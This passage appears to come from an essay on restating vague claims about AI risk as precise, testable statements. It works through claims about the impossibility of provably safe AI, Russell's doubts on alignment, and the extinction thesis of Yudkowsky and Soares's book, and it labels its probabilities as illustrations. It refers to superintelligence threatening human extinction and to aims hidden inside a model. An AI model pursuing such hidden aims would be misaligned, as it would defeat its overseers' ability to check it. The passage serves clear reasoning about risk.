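The templates can also clarify ambiguous sentences. The headline of the Ukrainian article, that mathematics has proved absolutely safe AI impossible, becomes: "No single program can determine, for every possible program running on a computer with unlimited memory, whether it will ever do harm. This applies to a regulator who wants one automatic checker for every AI that anyone might build." The second sentence shows that a claim about a regulator who reviews one model at a time would need a different argument.

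"Aligning AI with human goals might be impossible" needs the other template, because Russell offered no theorem. One version is: "There is a 95 per cent probability that, by 2040, developers using objectives fixed in advance will not have built a powerful AI that works in the open world for five years without serious harm. The probability would fall if less powerful systems with fixed objectives ran for years without such harm." Russell gave neither the dates nor the probability, which are included here to show what he would have to add before anyone could check his claim.

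The third sentence is the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's own wording allows a more exact version than the title, which sounds like a law of nature: "If AI companies build superintelligence this decade with anything like current methods, there is a 90 per cent chance that they will fail to prevent human extinction. That chance would fall if researchers could reliably find aims that other teams had hidden in a model." MIRI calls extinction the "expected outcome" without giving a figure, so the 90 per cent is again only an illustration. Someone who expects the methods to change before anybody builds superintelligence could accept this version and still think that people will probably survive.
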